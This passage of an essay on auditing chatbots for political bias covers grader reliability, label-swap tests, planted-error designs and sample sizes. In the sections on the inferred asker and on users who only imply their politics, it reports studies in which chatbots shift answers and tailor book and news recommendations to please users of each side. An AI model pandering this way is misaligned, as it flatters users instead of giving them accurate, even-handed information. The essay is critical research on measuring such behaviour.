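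Using the factual rating alone doesn't fully solve the problem, because 10 percent of it measures one-sidedness. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also object that the ratings are one person's opinions and that they reflect campaigns to discredit the press. Readers can reject that political argument and still accept that the factual rating partly measures one-sidedness. This flaw would be worse for books than for newspapers. *Room for Millions* and *A Smaller Intake* are supposed to argue one side, so a score that penalises them for it is a poor measure of their factual accuracy.

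The ratings also have poor coverage. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) could match them to only 18.7 percent of the references in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. An auditor who adjusts for such a score is therefore studying only the well-known fifth of the sources.

A better approach is to count something as an error only when people who usually disagree with each other accept that it is one. X, formerly Twitter, does roughly this with Community Notes, in which users write corrections to other users' posts. X publishes a note only if people with different outlooks rate it helpful. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 proposed notes. Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts concerned, and 70 percent of the posts whose notes met this standard, or 2.3 times as many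 as Democrats. In a random sample of posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, so the volume of posts doesn't explain the result.

Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 met the requirement for agreement. Counting all the proposed notes would have measured mostly how many people dislike Biden.

The researchers say that bias among raters can't explain the gap. That seems nearly right, but a false post can go unmarked if nobody proposes a note, and raters can agree and still be wrong. A similar panel could check twenty factual claims in each of two opposing books. It would miss any error that a book's supporters refuse to concede, and so would rate that book too favorably.

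### How models rate news outlets

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of three models, all now old, with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on criteria such as transparency and accuracy. The researchers showed each model text from the homepages of 2,302 sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites it rated unreliable. Among the sites it rated reliable, though, all three models judged right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

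This comparison holds the quality rating fixed, as the book example requires. It is reasonable evidence that the models were harder on right-leaning sites, but there could be another explanation, as in the noisy-ratings example. If right-leaning sites are less accurate on average, and a simple split into reliable and unreliable misses part of that difference, a fair model would produce the same pattern.

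The models were asked to pick out the words on each homepage that had determined their verdict, and for unreliable sites these included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Mentioning a politician doesn't make a site unreliable. The models couldn't check a site's correction policy from its headlines, so they may have judged partly by subject and vocabulary.

### Swapping the label

The simplest way to rule out a difference in quality is to keep the text the same and change only the name attached to it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, did this with twelve models, most of them small, and news stories about 3,855 events. For each event, the model chose among stories from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them.

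Showing the outlets' names made most models choose fewer right-leaning stories. When a right-leaning story carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, models still picked it. The name therefore accounted for much of the preference, and the article's quality can't explain that effect because the article stayed the same. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the preference, and sometimes strengthened it.

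Favoring a claim because of its source isn't always bias. A reader who can't check a surprising figure has good reason to trust an outlet with a record of accuracy over one without. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, the models did adjust for expertise, choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for medical papers and 19 percent for papers on computer vision. Whether such a preference is fair depends on whether the source has earned its reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that when two sources contradict each other, models favor the more popular one, though popularity is a poor guide to accuracy.

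Some label effects can't be explained by a difference in quality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, then asked the same models how far they agreed with each one. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, one with no author and nine with different supposed authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author, average agreement was above 90 percent. It fell in all four models when the supposed author was "a person from China".

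The fall was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In one case, the model scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, but the author's nationality doesn't change the strength of the argument. A chatbot might similarly mark down *A Smaller Intake* if it were attributed to a refugee, on the assumption that refugees would argue the other side.

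A label swap on a book shows how a chatbot reacts to the name but not to the argument, which stays the same in both conditions. It also works badly for famous books, because the chatbot may recognise the text and ignore the false name.

### Matching on quality

An auditor can use real items by matching them. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested twelve models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items from different websites only if the items met the same requirements in the user's request, and they rotated the order so that each item appeared in every position. Every model still tended to pick items from some sites and pass over items from others.

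The models' preference for certain sites often outweighed quality. In some comparisons, the item from a preferred site met one fewer requirement than the item from an avoided site. When a model selected only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. That figure was 2 percent when the worse item came from the avoided site, and 19 percent when the model had no clear preference between the sites.

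Matching controls only for differences that someone has recorded. Two hotels can both have a pool and free parking, but one may have a clearer description or better photographs. Song and colleagues therefore also hid the websites' names, which weakened the preference. When they swapped the names, an item was more likely to be selected if it carried a preferred one. An auditor who matched books on factual errors, length and sales could still miss that one was much better written.

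Another of their experiments shows how a real difference in quality can turn into bias. They trained three models to choose the better of two products from websites with invented names. In one version, the better product came from a particular website 80 percent of the time. After this training, when two products were equally good, the models chose the one from that website 70 to 75 percent of the time. When the better product had come from each website equally often in training, they chose each website about half the time.

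The models learned to prefer a website without being told to. This shortcut was usually right, but they also used it where it gave no useful information. Similarly, if restrictionist books in a model's training data were poor more often than other books, the model could learn to distrust restrictionism itself and warn about a good book because it is restrictionist. The experiment didn't involve politics, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

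Better information may weaken the shortcut. Models had justified some choices by assuming that a familiar shop would be cheap, so the researchers added the same price to both products. The preference shrank in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. A chatbot that has the full text of *A Smaller Intake* may likewise rely less on what it expects such a book to contain, though the smallest reductions suggest that it won't always.

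### Invented books with planted errors

An auditor can gain more control by writing the books, or at least a chapter of each, and deciding how good they are. The best version would vary quality within each side. Each side gets an accurate chapter and a copy with one planted error, such as a cost of immigration three times too high or three times too low. Suppose the chatbot gives these warning rates:

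| | Accurate chapter | Chapter with the error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| For more immigration | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| For less immigration | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The chatbot treats accurate chapters on both sides equally, so an auditor who tested only those would find no bias. It is biased in how strictly it checks for errors. A different chatbot might warn about 20 percent of the accurate restrictionist chapters and 50 percent of the faulty ones. Errors would raise its warning rate by the same amount on both sides, but the rate would be 10 points higher for restrictionist chapters, whether accurate or faulty. The two biases need different fixes, and an auditor can't tell them apart from one average per side.

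The planted errors have to be equally serious and equally easy to spot, which is difficult to arrange. A model may be more accurate about one set of official figures on the cost of immigration than another, which would make errors in that set easier to spot. The person writing the chapters may also argue one side more skilfully, so it would help to have supporters of each side write their own chapters.

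A more basic limit of invented books is that nobody has reviewed, banned or praised them. The chatbot can respond only to the text and to what it assumes about such books. This keeps a book's reputation from affecting the results, but a chatbot that treats every invented book fairly could still be unfair to a real one with a bad reputation.

### Changing labels, roles and evidence separately

Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, tries to break down the difference between two answers without first deciding whether it is justified. The tests, from May 2026, cover explanations of social conflict, mainly at work. Han looks at who gets the blame, who gets the benefit of the doubt, and whose complaint the model treats as reasonable.

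Each scenario appears in three forms. The surface form changes only the label. In one pair, the model explains why a Black or a White employee is repeatedly interrupted in meetings. The structural form replaces the labels with two roles, one with less assumed authority and one whose right to speak nobody questions. The conditional form brings the labels back and adds evidence for or against the person having less authority.

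If the answers differ with labels but become similar without them, the labels probably triggered a stock explanation. If the answers differ because the two roles differ, the model may be responding to something relevant. If the model gives the same explanation after the evidence changes, the explanation isn't based on the evidence.

Han built 32 such scenarios with nine prompts each, for a total of 288. Each scenario had two prompts in the surface form, two in the structural form, four in the conditional form, and one about the general principle. In 12 scenarios with GPT-5.1, and 11 with GPT-5-mini, a difference in the surface form became less stable in the other forms, so an audit that only swapped labels would have overstated it.

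The other 20 and 21 scenarios aren't all confirmed cases of uneven treatment. Han describes some as stable differences, but by rule the category also includes scenarios in which the answers hardly differed. The count of 12 is also hard to reconcile with the reported scores. A scenario needed a surface score of at least 2 to count, so twelve should total at least 24. But GPT-5.1's average of 0.656 under Han's main scoring method implies a total of 21 across all 32 scenarios. The count may come from an older scoring method with a higher average, or some scores may be negative.

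The scoring is the weakest part of the method. A language model graded the answers, and three sets of grading instructions produced three different results for the same GPT-5.1 run. Higher scores mean a larger difference between the two sides.

| Scoring method | Surface | Structural | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older single score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Separate features, such as blame and framing | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
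| Direct comparison of the two answers | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

Removing the labels reduces the differences on the older score but increases them on the other two. On eight more controversial scenarios, switching from the feature-based grader to the direct comparison cut the average surface difference from 1.25 to zero. A second human reader reviewed 20 selected cases, broadly supporting Han's reading in eight and disagreeing in six. In the remaining six, the score didn't measure what the readers thought important, for example because both answers had shifted towards the same side.

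A difference in the structural form can also be an appropriate response to the prompt. If the prompt describes one role as facing more suspicion than the other, a good answer should mention it. Han generated these role descriptions with AI assistance from a list with citations, and nobody independently checked whether each one is true of society. The method therefore can't show whether the model's assumptions about the two groups are true.

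The idea still works well for books. A tester could ask why readers distrust *A Smaller Intake*, then ask about an unnamed book whose main table triples the true figure, and then ask about both invented books with the same fact-check attached. If the chatbot casts doubt only on the restrictionist book, and stops doing so when given a clean fact-check, it was probably guessing at accuracy from the book's side in the debate.

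### Counting sources and scoring answers

Many complaints about chatbots rely on much simpler evidence. In March 2026, MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, asked six chatbots whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was right to require AI contractors to support all legal defence programmes. It reported that the five chatbots other than Grok had cited 20 left-leaning sources and three right-of-center ones.

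The count is lopsided, but it comes from one question asked on one day. It doesn't account for which outlets had covered the dispute or whether the cited articles were accurate. The 20 include the World Socialist Web Site as well as PBS, Politico and the Washington Post, and placing the last three nearer the centre would narrow the gap. A chatbot may also cite an article only for a quotation from Hegseth.

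*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) offered models ten outlets to cite and found that ChatGPT and Claude mostly chose the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN over the Washington Examiner, the New York Post and Fox News. But 62.5 percent of Claude's citations and 99.4 percent of Gemini's were to sources outside the list, so the comparison covers only a minority of either model's citations.

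NewsGuard came closer to holding quality constant. Its analysts asked seven chatbots questions based on the coverage of twelve partisan websites that pose as local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The chatbots cited the left-leaning sites in 36.3 percent of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent, according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). Respectability is unlikely to explain the gap, because none of the sites is respectable. The analysts suggest that the left-leaning sites may post far more often. Posting three times as much could account for the gap on its own.

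Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and scored the answers separately for accuracy, bias and choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error, with Grok worst at almost 52 percent. Biased answers from Grok mostly favoured the right, and those from the other three favoured the left.

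Scoring accuracy, bias and sourcing separately improves on the Media Research Center's count, because an answer that cites only left-leaning newspapers can still be accurate, and citing both sides doesn't make an answer correct. But Forum AI's most alarming figure, that 90 percent of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or sourcing, combines the three. Only 36 percent contained an error, so at least 54 percent must have failed on bias or sourcing alone, and readers can't tell how serious those failures were.

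Readers can't separate bias from quality without knowing how often the left-leaning answers were also the accurate ones, and the published account doesn't include that figure. Some of the sourcing failures are also debatable. The chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35 percent of answers about foreign policy, which is a fault if they relied on China's *Global Times* for facts, but reasonable if they cited it for the Chinese government's position. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts, so the earlier concerns about experts apply here too. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data.

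### The texts that exist or the evidence in them

If models do favour the left, the reason may be the quality of the left's arguments or something else. The Capital Gains essay *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right* argues that the reason is who writes the text that models learn from. A talented student who understands taxes can become a tax lawyer or a journalist who exposes tax avoidance, and the essay suggests that conservatives more often choose law, which pays better. The journalist produces far more of the text used in training.

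People who want change have to describe and defend it, whereas people content with things as they are may not write about them at all. The essay's example is gay marriage, which most Americans in 1986 saw no need to argue against. Opponents began writing about it after supporters did, and largely in the supporters' terms. The essay rejects the rival theory that progressives dominate the media because they are cleverer, arguing that the measured gap in verbal ability, about a fifth of a standard deviation, is much too small to explain the extent of their dominance.

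This account fits the finding by Ceron and colleagues that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in training data. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. Khan and colleagues searched ten large training collections for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared near the phrase more often. What people write about an outlet presumably matters more than how many texts mention it.

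The opposing argument is that models lean left because they follow the evidence, which more often favours the left. The Twitter studies partly support this, since conservative users shared more false or unreliable material even when mixed or Republican raters judged it. Germani and Spitale also cite earlier research on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during fine-tuning. Some of these favoured left-leaning content even after training on objectively true statements. This could mean that the truth tends to favour the left, that whoever collected the statements chose topics on which the left is right, or that the statements shared a vocabulary with left-leaning writing.

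A model that leaned left only because of the facts should have no lean on questions that evidence can't settle, such as whether the state should execute murderers. But readers saw a leftward slant in most models' answers to Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions, which mostly involved trade-offs between values. The supply of training text, or choices made in fine-tuning, must explain at least part of that slant.

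A model's answers about climate change can't show whether it is biased or responding to a difference in quality, because the evidence and most of the writing support the same conclusion. Claims that are awkward for the left would be more useful. Most economists think that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. A model that follows the evidence should state both plainly, and should be as quick to correct a popular left-wing book that denies them as it is to correct the table in *A Smaller Intake*.

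## How graders, wording and the apparent asker change the result

Two auditors can ask the same chatbot about *Room for Millions* and *A Smaller Intake* and reach opposite conclusions because their methods differ. The result can depend on whether they score the answers by keyword or with a panel of readers, whether they write as a university researcher or a conservative voter, and whether they collect 40 answers or 4,000.

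### Keywords, people and language models

A keyword rule takes few resources to run, gives the same answer the same score every time, and lets anyone check why an answer got that score. But it doesn't account for meaning, so it may have counted some denials as warnings in the challenged-books experiment.

People can notice faint praise or a missing argument, but their own politics affects their ratings. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans to rate chatbot answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and school vouchers. Participants gave their own position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their approval of it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

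| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A panel of liberals would have ranked GPT first among the five default answers, while a panel of conservatives would have ranked Claude first and GPT joint third. The questions came from Reddit posts, and answers to those worded in an emotionally or politically charged way got lower approval than answers to neutrally worded ones on the same issues.

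Participants also rated a one-sided answer that agreed with them as about as fair as the balanced answer, with an average difference of no more than two points. Some objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Auditors who use human graders therefore need people from both sides and should report their ratings separately, as Stray and colleagues do. They define a neutral answer as the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, among answers that couldn't please one side more without pleasing the other less. This definition is based on approval rather than accuracy, which is partly why they chose issues that depend on values.

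Language models grade faster and more consistently than people. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time.

Anthropic used a sample of 250 prompts to investigate the disagreements between Claude and GPT-5 as graders. The gap was widest for answers from Llama 4. GPT-5 was less strict about clarity and persuasiveness. It also sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do the task, for example because it only said that the issue was complex. The grading instructions cover evidence and persuasiveness, so Claude seems to have followed them more closely. Part of the disagreement may be technical, because Claude's grade depended on whether a probability passed a cut-off, and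 GPT-5's on its written verdict.

Agreement of 92 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, since most pairs pass. The six models in Anthropic's test averaged 89.5 percent. Two graders who each passed that share of pairs at random would still agree on about 81 percent of them:

$$0.895^2 + 0.105^2 \approx 0.812$$

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

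$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.812}{1 - 0.812} \approx 0.57$$

If both graders passed 95 percent of pairs, as they might for an even-handed model, the same 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. These figures are rough because the pass rates in the sample may have been different.

### Agreement doesn't show that graders are unbiased

Two models that grade essays can agree because they share a bias. If both learned from text that argues for immigration more fluently than against it, both might find the same pro-immigration essay more persuasive.

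Amayuelas and colleagues had a related problem choosing a grader for their 16-language study. Of the three candidates, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5.4-mini agreed most (kappa 0.61), but the researchers rejected both. Command A's refusal scores ran opposite to the other graders', as if the scale had been reversed. It also rated its own passages 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders did, though some of that may be general leniency. The researchers judged GPT-5.4-mini too lenient, based on the 12 disagreements mentioned earlier, and kept Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed least with the others. If they were right, a majority vote among the three would often have produced the wrong grade.

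Comparing a model with people doesn't fully solve the problem. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined graders of software work, such as code summaries. Researchers in that field usually compare a model's rating with the median of several people's ratings, which is a steadier target than one person's rating. This can make the model look better than a human grader who is compared only with other individuals. He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the remaining raters, and the best models from the original studies then scored below the human level on all three sets of tasks. The tasks weren't political, but the lesson probably applies to political grading too. The 92 and 85 percent figures suggest that models vary less than people, not that they grade more accurately. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026)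 describes earlier research in which two small models graded very consistently but tracked a human panel only weakly.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall argues that when a company uses its own model as the grader, the model may not detect a slant it shares, just as partisan people rarely think they are biased. He adds that models' ratings often differ from Americans' perceptions, and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves. The point about perceptions is the weakest of the three, because the public can be wrong too. Hall is a paid adviser on unrelated matters to Meta, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

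In Anthropic's results, Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly above the Claude models, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply favour its own company's models. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that models favour their own output, and that later research linked this to how familiar the text is, not only to who produced it. A Claude grader might therefore still favour any answer that reads like Claude's, whichever company's model wrote it.

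*Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international conflicts, addresses much of this objection. Its main grader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers tested no Anthropic models. A grader from another company rescored every pair, and both graders rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden. Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the AI graders' scores. Both AI graders ranked the tested models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

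Hiding names would work less well for political books, because the argument reveals which side it supports. An auditor could instead have an editor weaken one essay in each pair, the left's half the time and the right's the other half. A grader that detected the damage more often on one side would be biased, even if it agreed closely with other graders. The auditor should also vary the grading instructions, since Han got three different results from the same answers by changing them.

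### Who the model thinks is asking

Even a perfect grader can score only the answers the auditor receives, and those may depend on who the auditor seems to be. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026). They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 the same multiple-choice questions and changed only a sentence placed before them.

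Most of the questions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, so the researchers knew how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans had answered. They measured how far a model's choice was from each group's answers. Suppose a question has three options, from most liberal to most conservative, and Democrats split 70, 20 and 10 percent while Republicans split 10, 20 and 70. If a model picks the first option, Democrats are on average 0.4 steps away (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) and Republicans 1.6, so the model counts as closer to Democrats on that question.

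The table shows the results for the 500 questions on which the parties differed most.

| Sentence before the question | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| The asker is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the result with no sentence |
| The asker is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| The asker works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank | Slightly higher than for the university researcher |
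| The asker works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank | Clearly lower than with no sentence |
| The asker is a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label lowered the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and the progressive label raised it by 10 to 17. With the conservative label, the share fell most for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to 14 to 15 percent. On the Political Compass Test, the conservative label moved five of the six models from the left half of the scale to the right, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

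Törnberg and Schimmel use average distances instead of shares and estimate that the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one. That ratio is fragile because the leftward shift was tiny and disappeared in the average of four runs. Much of the difference in the shares may also come from a ceiling, since a model already closer to Democrats on three quarters of questions can't move much further left. By a rough measure that uses the midpoint of each range, the models accommodated both sides about equally. The progressive label moved them about three fifths of the way to 100 percent, and the conservative label moved them about the same fraction of the way to zero.

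The wording of the labels may have exaggerated both shifts. A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think instruction-following probably explains some of the effect but can't explain all of it. The think-tank labels support this view, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" doesn't have that ambiguity and still moved the answers to the right, though by less.

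The researchers argue that models also infer who is asking without being told. They asked each model which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". When the asker was unlabeled, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent. They named the Democratic answer 87 percent of the time for an asker labeled progressive and 19 percent for one labeled conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

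This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct may simply be treating the correct answer as the one the asker wants. The models also rated the likely asker's politics at 3.9, almost the exact midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers also point out that models' descriptions of their reasoning may not match how they produce answers.

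### Do these results undermine audits?

These results undermine the idea that one score captures a model's fixed political position, but they don't show that the usual left lean exists only in audits. On the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also described the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree, or a student doing homework, and the answers barely changed. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, they moved 0.04 to the right for the ordinary American, 0.03 to the right for the retiree and 0.01 to the left for the student, compared with 0.47 to the right for a conservative Republican. If the lean had come mainly from a guess that the asker was an academic, describing the asker as an ordinary American should have reduced it much more.

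So an audit with no label is probably a fair guide to what users get if they reveal nothing about their politics, but it is a poor guide to what openly conservative users get. If a fifth of users identified themselves as conservative, a fifth as progressive and the rest as neither, the midpoints in the table would put the average answer closer to Democrats on about 68 percent of questions, only slightly below the 73.5 percent in the standard audit. That average would hide a large difference between users.

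Standard tests can have other slants too. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of the Political Compass Test's statements as right-leaning and 20 as left-leaning, so a model that agreed with every statement would score as moderately right-wing. The models still scored left of center, which makes that result a little stronger.

An auditor of book recommendations could ask about both books without stating a political identity, then as a conservative, then as a progressive. Comparing the three sets of answers would reveal sycophancy that averaging them would hide.

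### Users who only imply their politics

Because few people begin a question by naming their party, *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users who revealed their ideology only through their arguments. These simulated users debated immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok in January and February 2026. Each user was one of five political types, from extreme liberal to extreme conservative, and was confrontational, curious or sympathetic. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times.

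Each simulated user tried to persuade the chatbot, then ended the conversation with one codeword if it succeeded and another if it gave up. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. That figure is hard to interpret because the simulated user decided whether the chatbot had agreed. Some of the agreement was also reasonable, since a chatbot can accept that US elections are generally secure or that people may question official medical claims without being sycophantic.

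The news recommendations are clearer evidence. Grok made 81 percent of its recommendations of outlets that AllSides rates as left-wing to the two liberal types of user, and 95 percent of its recommendations of outlets rated as right-wing to the two conservative types. These figures conflict with Bisbee and colleagues' statement that Grok spread right-leaning sources widely and reserved left-leaning ones for liberals, because the right-wing recommendations were more concentrated on one side. ChatGPT also tailored its suggestions, though it recommended liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of users.

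The chatbots adapted much less on factual questions. After the debates, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020. ChatGPT plainly denied this to extreme conservatives about 60 to 70 percent of the time, and to centrists and liberals more than 85 percent of the time. Its answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good and on what causes global warming didn't vary with the user's politics. The election result is less certain because the researchers scored these answers by keyword. Their rule counts "no evidence" as a plain denial, but they describe "there is no credible evidence of widespread fraud" as a hedge.

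The researchers also asked for book recommendations, the closest test in this research to the case of the two invented books. They classified 61 frequently recommended authors as left, centre or right. The table shows which users received each chatbot's recommendations of left-leaning and right-leaning authors. Each figure would be 20 percent if the user's politics made no difference.

| Simulated user | ChatGPT, left authors | ChatGPT, right authors | Grok, left authors | Grok, right authors |
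|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberal | 29% | 2% | 65% | 1% |
| Mainstream liberal | 22% | 12% | 19% | 5% |
| Centrist | 20% | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| Mainstream conservative | 15% | 23% | 1% | 41% |
| Extreme conservative | 14% | 53% | 1% | 44% |

Grok almost always recommended authors who shared the user's politics. For example, 98 percent of its recommendations of Naomi Klein, a left-wing critic of capitalism, went to the extreme liberal. ChatGPT recommended left-leaning authors to everyone. It rarely recommended right-leaning authors, and did so mostly to conservatives. An auditor who asked ChatGPT for books without any earlier conversation might notice the shortage of right-leaning authors but would miss how the recommendations vary with the user's politics.

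The test can't show whether the tailoring made the lists worse. The 61 authors account for only about half of the recommendations. The right-leaning group includes Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Suzanne Humphries, who are known for opposing vaccines, alongside the economists Friedrich Hayek and Thomas Sowell. The table therefore doesn't separate matters of taste, such as recommending Hayek to a conservative, from failures of source quality, such as recommending an inaccurate book about vaccines to someone who already distrusts them.

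Bisbee and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also analysed 7,674 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, scoring the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms) to +1 (conservative terms). When the user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. The chatbot thus tended to echo its users' terms, a much weaker form of sycophancy than recommending different books.

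According to the news site Hvylya, an analysis by the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch found that every major chatbot nudges users towards more moderate views. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This seems to conflict with the earlier findings, but both could be true. A chatbot that moves halfway towards an extreme user's position is accommodating that user, but it is still more moderate than they are.

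### How many answers an audit needs

An audit also needs enough answers to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose a chatbot attaches a warning to 30 percent of its answers about books for more immigration and 40 percent of its answers about books for less. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If every answer is independent, the number needed for each side is

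$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 356$$

where $p_1$ is 0.30, $p_2$ is 0.40 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

Answers about the same book aren't independent, though. If a chatbot warns about *A Smaller Intake* when asked for a summary, it will probably also do so when asked for a review. The within-book correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing the book doesn't help to predict whether an answer contains a warning, and 1 if every answer about a book is the same. With *m* answers per book, the auditor has to multiply the sample by

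$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Yu and colleagues asked 17 questions about each book. If the correlation between answers about the same book is 0.3, *D* is 1 + 16 × 0.3 = 5.8, and the number of answers needed on each side rises from 356 to about 2,065, or 122 books at 17 answers each.

Asking more questions about each book helps surprisingly little.

| Answers per book | Books needed per side | Answers per side |
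|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 5 | 157 | 785 |
| 17 | 122 | 2,074 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |

Asking more questions about the same 106 books would give the auditor a better estimate of how the chatbot treats those books, but no number of questions about them would show how it treats others.

Suppose an auditor ignores this and asks 17 questions about each of 21 books per side. The 357 answers per side carry only as much information as 62 independent answers, so the true margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, not the 7 points the auditor would calculate. If the chatbot treated both sides identically, this auditor would still report a statistically significant difference about 42 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

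The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and it would be much higher if the auditor repeated one question. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models the same multiple-choice question four times, the models usually chose the same letter every time. At a correlation of 0.9, an auditor would need 323 books per side. Differently worded questions give more information than repeats. But in the 16-language study, where wording caused most of the variation, even ten answers gave an unreliable estimate for any one combination of model, language and topic.

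The challenged-books experiment, with 200 books in each set, was large enough by this standard. If answers about the same book had a correlation of 0.3, each model's 3,400 answers per set were equivalent to about 586 independent ones. An audit of immigration books would be harder, because there may not be 122 comparable books on each side. With 20 per side, it could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. Pairing the books closely would help, because differences between topics would partly cancel out. An auditor could also combine several disputes, but the result would be an average across them.

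### The model and the product

Many auditors use the programming interface because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. Törnberg and Schimmel used it without a system prompt. Besides a system prompt, consumer products often add web search and a memory of earlier conversations, either of which can change an answer about a book.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT adjusts its answers to a user's apparent politics. The study entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT did adjust its answers. With no information about the user, its answers were most similar to those it gave people with left-leaning opinions, which fits the results that Törnberg and Schimmel got through the interface. Auditors who test a product from their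 own accounts may therefore be measuring answers tailored to them.

Search can change the facts available to a chatbot. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers from the same model, GPT-5.1. Each fact-checker could search only news sites on its own side and had a system prompt instructing it to reflect that side's ideology. A product's slant therefore doesn't depend on the model alone. Because the sources and instructions were changed together, we can't tell which mattered more. Search could also make a chatbot fairer if it finds a book's full text.

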